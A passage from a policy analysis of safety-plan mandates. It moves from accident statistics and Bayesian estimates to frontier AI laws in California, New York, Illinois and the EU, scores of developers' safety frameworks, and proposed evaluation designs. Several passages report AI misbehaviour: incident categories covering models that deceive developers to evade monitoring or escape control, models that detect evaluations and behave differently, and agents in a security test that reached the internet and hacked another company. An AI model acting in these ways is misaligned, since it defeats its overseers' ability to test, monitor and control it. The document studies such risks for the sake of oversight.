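The National Academies warn of a "streetlight effect", in which regulators concentrate on whatever is easiest to measure. Their report's closing chapter, *Summary Assessment*, suggests that precursors may not be linked closely enough to major accidents to justify enforceable targets, but can still help regulators monitor a rule. That seems right, especially since a target would give firms another reason not to report precursors.

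### Repairs, pooled data and random start dates

Intermediate outcomes, such as repairs, show whether a plan changed anything at the plant, and they happen often enough to measure. But researchers still have to estimate how many accidents those changes prevented, as with the repairs on US gas pipelines.

Pooling data across countries gives researchers more accidents to study. With ten countries that each have four accidents a year, they would need less than four years of data on each side of a law to detect a 30% fall. But the laws differ. British and Norwegian offshore operators must convince the regulator that their safety plans are sound before they start work, while US pipeline operators don't need advance approval for theirs. Pooled data would give an average effect that might not apply to either system. If all the countries adopted their laws at about the same time, a fall in the oil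 price could also affect them all at once.

Choosing by lottery which firms must comply first would largely solve the problem of laws that follow disasters, because the early and late starters would have had the same bad year. US plants under EPA's chemical accident rule had 81 accidents in 2023. If EPA had introduced a new duty at a random half of these plants, it could have detected a 30% fall in accidents in less than four years.

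Such a trial would show whether the duty prevented ordinary accidents, but it could not measure the effect on disasters like Bhopal. Morgenstern explains that experiments are rare in environmental protection because governments are very reluctant to treat groups of people differently. That objection is weaker for a law that is phased in, because some firms have to wait anyway.

### Estimates that state the prior

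Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior, a statement of what the analyst believed beforehand. For accident rates, a simple version treats the prior as if it were extra data:

estimated risk = (prior accidents + observed accidents) / (prior plant-years + observed plant-years)

Suppose one analyst starts with a prior equivalent to having seen one explosion in 1,000 plant-years, and another with a prior equivalent to one in 100. After 500 plant-years with no explosion, the first estimates the annual risk at 1 in 1,500 and the second at 1 in 600. Their estimates were tenfold apart and are now 2.5-fold apart, and the remaining gap clearly comes from their different priors.

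The choice of prior matters most when no events have been observed yet. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the example of a new contrast agent, a substance doctors use in X-ray imaging. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients reacted to the new one. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's reaction rate. A prior based on the old agent's record lowers that limit to 0.11%. Priors that statisticians consider neutral give limits from almost zero to 1.8%, so even an analyst who wants a neutral prior has to choose among them.

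Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious estimate can mislead. A baby was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the false positive rate was the rule of three's upper limit, the baby had a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. With their best estimate of the rate, the chance was 5.3%. Similarly, a regulator who used a cautiously high estimate of the accident rate without a law could exaggerate how many accidents the law prevented.

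A prior estimate of the law's effect can also stop people from reading too much into a short record. Suppose an analyst expects a planning mandate to cut accidents by about 10%, and is 95% sure that the true effect is between a 26% fall and a 10% rise. Accidents then fall by 30%, from 40 in the ten years before the law to 28 in the ten years after. Those 20 years of data move the analyst's estimate of the reduction only from 10% to about 13%. Someone who expected a larger effect would end up with a larger estimate.

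### The National Academies' conclusions

PHMSA, the US pipeline regulator, commissioned the National Academies' study partly to learn how to defend rules whose effects it could not measure. The study committee compared pipeline and offshore oil rules in four countries. It concluded that changes in the risk of rare disasters seldom show up in accident data, whatever kind of rule the regulator uses. Requiring a firm to prove that its plan had reduced disasters would therefore be impractical.

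The National Academies recommend judging a planning mandate by whether it suits the problem. A mandate makes sense when dangers are complex and differ from site to site, if firms can analyse them and the regulator has staff who can challenge the analysis. Without those conditions, the rule will probably work less well. The Academies also advise combining planning mandates with narrower rules for specific dangers.

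This advice is sensible, but it depends more on theory than on results, and a regulator could use it to defend a rule however many accidents happened. That is a good reason to check the conditions directly, for example by testing whether inspectors can find faults deliberately put into a plan. The committee itself complains that claims about different kinds of rules are too often anecdotal and that systematic research is lacking.

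The National Academies found very few estimates of what planning mandates achieve. Besides Norway's index, they mention insurance data showing that damage claims fell 40% in roughly the ten years after OSHA introduced its process safety rule for chemical plants. The figure has no comparison group, and a few large explosions could change it considerably.

The committee knew of only one study that could support a causal link, Bennear's comparison of toxic releases across US states. Factories release chemicals every year, so she did not have to rely on counts of rare disasters. But the committee notes that the factories under planning laws no longer showed a statistically significant improvement after six years.

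## Frontier AI safety plan laws and the first compliance records

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to write safety plans, known as frontier safety frameworks. California's took effect in January 2026, while New York's planning duty starts in 2027 and Illinois's in 2028. Anyone can already check which developers have published a framework and how specific it is. There is much less public evidence on whether developers follow their frameworks, and none that could establish whether the risk of a catastrophe has fallen.

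### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Only large developers, defined as those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must write safety plans.

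A large developer has to write a framework, publish it, carry it out and comply with it. The framework concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law counts only incidents in which a model:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
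- carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards applied when a model reaches them, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The law doesn't set the thresholds or name the safeguards.

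Suppose a developer's safety framework says it will test whether each new model helps users with biological weapons, and will not release a model that scores above a certain level until it has blocked that help. If the developer releases such a model without the block, the state attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million. If the framework says only that the developer "may consider" further safeguards, releasing the model without them does not violate it.

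With each new model, large developers must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must not make materially false statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

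### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill from the New York State Assembly (2026) replaced the original text with language very close to California's. One difference is that the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each of the ten matters. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs. California and Illinois protect safety staff who report violations, but New York's bill has no such section.

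The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of the duties in California's law and adds a yearly outside audit. The act takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois auditor has to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework rules, explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did under the old system in Gujarat. The auditor also does not have to judge whether the framework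 is any good.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and enforcement starts a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

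The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) specifies what a framework contains in more detail than the state laws do. A developer has to define tiers of risk, justify its criteria for accepting a risk, and describe the safeguards each tier would need. It also has to estimate when it will first have a model in a higher tier than its current models. Before putting a model on the market, it has to carry out a full risk assessment. If the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again.

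The EU's AI Office gets access to the unredacted framework within five business days of its adoption. At least once a year after a model goes on the market, the developer must assess whether its framework suits the risks and whether it has followed the framework, and list any lapses and the reasons for them. No American state directly asks developers for such a list. The developer compiles the list itself, so its usefulness to the regulator depends on the developer's honesty.

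### Deadlines and penalties compared

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Who has to plan | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Must they follow the plan? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once they sign |
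| Who sees the plan | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The AI Office, without redactions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Audit of compliance | No duty | No duty | Yearly, by an outside auditor | Developer assesses itself at least yearly |
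| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Fines under the AI Act |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company required to write a plan. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. However, the state laws don't define what counts as a single violation, so a court might find several in one careless release.

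The periods for reporting incidents also start at different points. Suppose a developer has good reason to believe on 1 March that an incident has occurred, and confirms it on 10 March. In Illinois, the report is due by 4 March. New York's rule, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, counts 72 hours from either date without specifying which applies, so the deadline could be 4 March or 13 March. California counts 15 days from when the developer "discovers" the incident, so the deadline could be 16 March or 25 March.

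Under the EU code, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

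The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes one set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors could start work a year before the Illinois audit duty begins, but a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking a law.

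### What the frameworks contain

The laws had little to do with the leading developers having frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to write them, and California's legislature acknowledged in its law that the major developers had already done so.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the 12 companies that had kept their promise to publish one. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. Mistral has since signed the EU code, so it has to write a framework if it offers a model with systemic risk. A framework from Mistral would be a clearer effect of regulation than another from a company that already had one.

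Stelling and colleagues, who did the work at the research organisation SaferAI, used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework between 0% and 100% on each criterion. A score of 25% means that the framework partly addresses the matter with few details, and 50% means decent information with important gaps. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four groups, and the overall score is the average of the four group scores:

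overall = (identification + analysis + treatment + governance) / 4

The table gives the results for the five highest-scoring companies and the median for all 12. The last row gives the score a company would get if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
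| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%. Almost no company committed to looking for kinds of danger not yet identified. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

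These scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and note that other industries have had decades to develop similar practices. But the last row of the table suggests that immature science doesn't fully explain the low scores, since a company could score three times the median by copying what its competitors have already promised.

The ranking is less reliable than the overall picture. Without the governance scores, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33% to 29%, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework. AI Lab Watch, a separate project that assesses more than firms' frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

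The scoring involved judgement, and the check on it was fairly weak. One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. Reviewers who can see the first score may be drawn towards it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who score separately. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so others can check them.

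A high score also wouldn't prove that a framework is safe. A company could score well by defining its danger thresholds clearly, but set them so high that no model would reach them before release.

### Changes to the frameworks

The evaluation first appeared in December 2025, a month before California's law took effect, so it mostly describes what companies wrote voluntarily. Repeating it with the same criteria could show whether the law made frameworks more specific. However, the EU code and the voluntary commitments apply to many of the same companies, so they could also explain any change.

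It is also hard to decide which of Anthropic's documents to score. The company published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of the policy because it was more comprehensive. If the compliance framework is what binds Anthropic under California's law, promises that appear only in the policy may have no legal force there. Anthropic released a third version of the policy in February 2026, after the law took effect. The published scores don't cover that version, so they can't be used to judge whether it is stricter or looser.

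Before the laws, some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. xAI's draft framework included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published that August, omitted the thresholds. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't establish why xAI removed them.

Under California's law, a developer that makes a material change to its safety framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. That should make any weakening easier to notice, but the law doesn't forbid it. A developer could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model that would have failed the old one, and explain the change a few weeks later. The EU code requires a changelog and a framework that remains "state-of-the-art", which gives the AI Office some basis for objecting.

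### Whether developers follow their frameworks

Outsiders can easily check whether a firm has kept a promise to publish something. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. California's law, which took effect later, requires large developers to publish a report on each new model, so a large developer that did the same now would break the law whatever its framework promised.

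Outsiders can check whether a company published its documents much more easily than whether it ran its tests properly or its managers took the results seriously. The breaches that become public are therefore likely to be failures to publish, even if failures to test are more common or more serious. A company's own report on a new model is weak evidence on either point. The ban on false statements discourages outright lies, but an honest report can still describe a superficial test.

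Vague wording causes a similar problem for enforcement. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would violate a company's own framework. If a framework commits a company to pausing development "as appropriate", the attorney general would have to prove that a pause was appropriate, which the company could easily dispute. A year without a lawsuit could mean that companies kept their promises, that they had promised very little, or that outsiders could not tell whether they had broken a promise.

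Employees are probably the best source of evidence until the Illinois audits begin. California protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they report violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports received. The auditors hired under the White House accord may also learn a good deal, but the public will benefit only if the companies release the auditors' findings.

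### Whether risk has fallen

Incident reports are the most obvious data on risk, but the public will get this information late and in little detail. Developers' reports to the three states are exempt from public records laws. Each state will instead publish an anonymized annual summary, starting in January of 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A developer may have to report the same incident to all three, so adding the states' totals could count it three times.

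The state laws also leave out many near misses. They recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

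California would not require a report if thieves copied a frontier model's weights but nobody had yet been hurt, even though the theft might be an important warning. Only the last category of reportable incident covers a danger before it has harmed anyone. The developer decides whether the risk was materially higher, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same behaviour. The EU code makes more use of near misses, because a developer must reassess its framework after one that suggests an unacceptable risk.

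An early count of zero critical safety incidents would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If 12 developers all went a year without one, the true rate could still be roughly one incident per developer every five years.

A rising count would be just as hard to interpret. Compulsory reporting began with the laws, so there is no comparable count from before them. Models are also becoming more capable, and companies are using them more widely, so incidents could increase even if the frameworks prevented many others.

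## Which findings carry over to AI developers

There are almost no results from the AI laws yet, so people who argue about them look to older industries. The comparison gives some reason to expect that regulators can hold AI developers to their plans, mainly because there are few developers to watch. It gives less reason to expect that the plans will prevent a catastrophe, because acting on a plan seldom saves an AI developer money and even the developers don't fully understand the hazards.

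### The argument for a leash

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that governments should regulate AI mainly through planning mandates. They compare fixed standards to guardrails, which keep cars on an already mapped road, and planning mandates to a dog's leash, which leaves room to explore but needs someone to hold it.

They argue that AI products, which range from film recommendations to cancer screening and self-driving cars, can do harm in equally varied ways. The technology also changes quickly, and developers know more about it than regulators do, so a fixed rule can easily fail to prevent the harm it targets. For example, if a regulator bans the use of race as a variable, a model may discriminate by zip code instead.

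A planning mandate would require a developer to document what its system is for, look for ways it could fail, reduce the risks and keep checking after release. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of such a plan might have led to more night-time testing of the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They would still allow some narrow fixed rules, such as requiring a chatbot to give a crisis hotline number to a user who asks about self-harm.

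Coglianese and Crum cite Bennear's study of toxic releases and Minor and Parrett's study of juice as evidence that planning mandates reduce risk. Both studies found improvements, but juice processors also had to meet a fixed standard for killing germs, and the improvement at the factories Bennear studied was no longer statistically significant after six years. Coglianese and Crum also say that good results are "never guaranteed". Without continuing oversight, they expect some firms to "go through the motions", so they want regulators or outside auditors to check how firms manage their risks.

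The point about variety applies better to AI as a whole than to the frontier laws, which cover a small group of companies that build similar models by similar methods. Coglianese and Lazer thought a regulator could prescribe one method to similar firms if their technology changes slowly. The case for letting frontier developers write their own plans therefore depends mostly on how fast the technology changes.

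### Other lessons from older industries

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, draw on the history of tobacco and energy companies, whose own research confirmed that their products were harmful while they publicly cast doubt on it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should require AI developers to disclose what they know and have it independently verified. They add that AI companies do not necessarily share the motives of tobacco companies.

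Their examples of successful regulation include building codes and seat belts, which have saved an estimated 8,900 lives a year in the United States. These examples show that safety rules can work without crippling an industry, but both are fixed standards, so they are not evidence for planning mandates. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that a seat belt protects the person who wears it, whereas nobody can opt out of the risks AI poses to society.

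Some AI developers have adopted safety cases from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have borrowed the name without most of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks. In an AI safety case, by contrast, developers usually argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues think this could lead to "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision already made.

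AI developers can't cite aviation's safety record in support of their own plans unless they use its methods. But they may be unable to copy those methods closely, because they often learn what a model can do only after training it. The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft also failed, even though the industry had decades of experience.

The economist Roland Fryer is more sceptical of the laws themselves, arguing in a Wall Street Journal essay summarised on the website aritang that they create paperwork without revealing how risky each firm is. The scores from Stelling and colleagues show that published frameworks do reveal some differences between firms, but a careless company can still publish a well-written framework.

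### Few developers and public plans

Regulators in the older programs had thousands of sites to cover, but only 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks by the end of 2025. A state could read every framework closely, visit every developer and interview its staff each year, which should make enforcement more effective.

The frameworks are also public, apart from redactions, while Massachusetts plants keep their toxics plans private. Researchers, journalists and competitors can therefore point out weak promises, and employees can compare the promises with what they see at work.

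Having so few AI developers has drawbacks too. If one factory in 10,000 ignores its solvent plan, total releases hardly change, but one careless AI developer could account for most of the danger. Auditors would also have few possible clients, so losing one would hurt their business. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how dependence on large clients distorted financial audits. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting.

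### Whether acting on a plan pays

Toxics planning worked partly because using less solvent saved firms money. Some safety work also benefits AI developers financially. Protecting a model's weights from theft protects the company's investment, and customers want models that do what they ask. But spending another month testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons mostly benefits people who aren't the developer's customers.

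Delay can cost a company more than a fine. The smallest company that has to write a framework earns about $42 million a month. If a month's delay cost it a tenth of that, it would lose about $4 million, four times California's maximum penalty for a violation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) discusses research by Schuett, who notes that the high cost of pausing development gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

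Lawsuits may not make up the difference. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little reason to worry that major developers would be too poor to pay for the harm they cause. But it argues that they are unlikely to be liable for some harms that arise when many AI systems interact, because it would be hard to prove who caused what. In this respect AI developers resemble food processors more than factories that waste solvent. They need a legal reason to act as well as to plan, and the state laws give them only a weak reason to act.

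Competition also gives AI developers a reason not to delay a release. A factory could usually change its solvent without losing customers, but a developer that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival. Brundage and colleagues describe similar commercial pressure at Boeing. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing itself certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX, and 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the regulator reported undue pressure from managers. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

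A law that applies to every developer could reduce this pressure. In September 2026, executives of several major AI companies called for an industry-wide slowdown (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). They may accept limits that also bind their rivals. But a planning mandate lets each developer set its own danger thresholds, so a company with a loose framework can still release a model while a stricter rival waits. A fixed standard would hold both to the same limit.

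Bommasani and colleagues hope that public disclosure and independent checks will start a "race to the top" on safety. That could happen, but only if customers or investors care which developers are safer and can identify them.

### Hazards that developers don't fully understand

Planning works best when the firm knows its hazards or can find them by looking. A juice company can look up the temperature that kills *E. coli*, and food scientists can draw on more than a century of research. AI developers have no comparable body of knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), their safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power.

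Tests of AI models are also less reliable than physical measurements such as temperature readings, because a model may behave differently during a test. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated. A developer could therefore carry out every test it promised and still underestimate the danger.

This uncertainty strengthens the case for requiring plans but may reduce how much they help. Coglianese and Crum think a planning mandate may often be the only practical option where harms are hard to define, because a regulator can't write a fixed rule against a danger it can't describe. But the theory behind planning mandates assumes that firms know more than regulators, and an AI developer could know more and still, like the oyster dealer, be unable to remove a hazard it has identified.

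AI developers' plans also go out of date faster. Massachusetts plants revise their plans every two years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

The developers' large technical staffs partly offset these problems. A metal shop may ask one engineer to write its toxics plan alongside other work, while leading AI developers employ whole teams to look for dangerous abilities in their models. Those teams should find more of the hazards. But managers still have to act on the findings, and having enough engineers did not prevent the explosions at San Bruno and Texas City.

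### Who can judge a plan

Older regulators often checked only that a plan existed because they lacked the time or skill to judge its quality. The new AI offices could have the same problem. New York's office announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, just over three months before the RAISE Act's start date. The state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

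Outside experts could help. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the main non-profit and government organisations that test frontier AI for safety together had a few hundred full-time employees. Even 300 people would be 25 for each of a dozen developers, a ratio no workplace inspectorate could match. But most of these testers don't work for the states that passed these laws, and developers decide what the testers may see. Testers rarely get more than a few weeks to assess a model, and sometimes get only days.

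California's law requires developers to follow their frameworks, so Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is too harsh when it criticises the law for requiring only "disclosure of intent". But the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check that developers comply.

### What the laws add

A planning mandate can have only a small effect on firms that would have planned anyway. Many factories had probably never tracked their solvent use before a law required it, but the leading AI developers already had safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice.

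The laws may therefore matter most for developers that had no framework and for established ones that later want to weaken theirs. Preventing a company from quietly dropping a promise could be valuable, but a before-and-after comparison would show no change.

### Why a 30% cut in toxic releases is no guide to AI risk

Bennear's 30% figure should not be applied to the chance of an AI catastrophe. She could measure what factories released each year, but a catastrophe may never happen, and there is no agreed way to estimate its probability from a developer's practices.

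Her figure is also an average over thousands of plants, while catastrophic risk may depend on the worst developer. Suppose 11 developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a twelfth has a 3% chance. If a planning law halves the risk at the first 11 but doesn't change it at the twelfth, developers cut their risk by 46% on average, but the total risk falls by only 13%, from about 4.1% to 3.6%. This pattern is quite possible, since the Bangladeshi safety committees mainly helped factories that were already well managed.

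Partial improvements may also achieve less in AI than in factories. A factory that cuts its solvent vapour by 30% reduces its neighbours' exposure by roughly 30%. But if there are ten ways to trick a model into helping with a weapon and the developer blocks three, a determined user can try the other seven. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about computer security, where attackers look for gaps in each layer of defence.

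The danger from AI models is also changing. If safety plans cut the risk from each model by 30% but the next generation of models is twice as dangerous, the risk still rises by 40%. The older studies are more useful for predicting how firms will respond to a planning law than how much harm it will prevent.

### An evaluation that could start now

Researchers could still find out whether the AI laws change what developers do, but waiting would make this harder, because baseline data are lost as staff leave and companies delete records. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues more generally that governments that insist on evidence before they act can end up with less of it.

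The baseline year for California's law is 2025, and Stelling and colleagues have already scored the promises in companies' frameworks at that time. Reviewers could score later versions without seeing the company's name or the date. To measure what companies did as well, an evaluator would need confidential access to old test logs, approval emails and records of release decisions. Useful measures include how many of the promised tests staff ran, how many days they had to run them, and how many serious problems were unresolved when the company released the model.

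Counting only the incidents that a law covers would leave out too much. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test gained access to the internet and hacked another company (Narayan 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). California's law did not cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho 2026). An evaluation should count such escapes as precursors of harm, even when nobody was hurt, and divide the count by the hours that agents ran, so that heavier use isn't mistaken for greater danger.

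Planted faults could help correct for changes in reporting. Suppose an evaluator secretly plants 20 faults at a developer, and the developer's monitoring catches 15. If the developer also reports 30 real incidents, the true number is probably about 40. The next year, the monitoring catches 18 of 20 planted faults and the developer reports 36 real incidents, which again implies a true number of about 40. Reported incidents have risen by 20%, but only because monitoring improved. The correction is rough with so few planted faults, and it assumes that real incidents are no harder to notice than planted ones.

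**Randomly assigned auditors.** The Gujarat trial is the obvious model, but a dozen developers are too few to divide into two groups. An evaluator could instead randomly send half of each developer's promises to auditors the company chose and half to auditors an independent body assigned. If 12 frameworks contained 30 checkable promises each, each type of auditor would check 180. If the chosen auditors found that developers broke 5% of these promises and the assigned ones found 20%, that would be good evidence that the chosen auditors were too lenient, because chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large if the promises were roughly independent.

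To test whether audits change behaviour, the same body could randomly choose the subject of each developer's next in-depth audit, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and announce it in advance. If practices improved more in the chosen subjects than in the others, the audits probably helped, though staff might have neglected the other subjects while preparing.

Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on which way of paying auditors works best, so even a small trial would be useful. A proposed second New York law would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). A state that licenses auditors could also assign them by lottery. Companies hiring auditors under the White House accord could agree to a lottery without waiting for a law.

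**Laws and dates.** The staggered start of the laws allows several comparisons, none of them clean.

| Comparison | What it might reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same developers in 2025 and 2026 | Whether practices changed after California's law began | The EU's rules began at nearly the same time |
| Developers just above and just below $500 million in revenue | Whether the duty to write a framework matters | Very few companies are near the line |
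| Practices a law covers and practices it doesn't, at the same developer | Whether the law changed priorities | Staff may move from one to the other |
| Developers before and after Illinois audits begin in 2028 | Whether compulsory audits add anything | Voluntary audits may start earlier |

The main obstacle is that a frontier developer usually trains one model and applies one safety policy to it everywhere, so a law in one state changes its practices in all of them. Bennear could compare factories in states with a planning law to factories elsewhere, but comparing states would show no effect on AI developers even if the law had greatly changed their practices. The third comparison in the table avoids this problem and is probably the most useful of the four.

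California's rules are also still changing. After the summer's incidents, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If incidents become rarer in 2027, regression to the mean and the new standards could each explain part of the fall. Evaluators should therefore choose their measures and publish their planned analysis before the next rules take effect.
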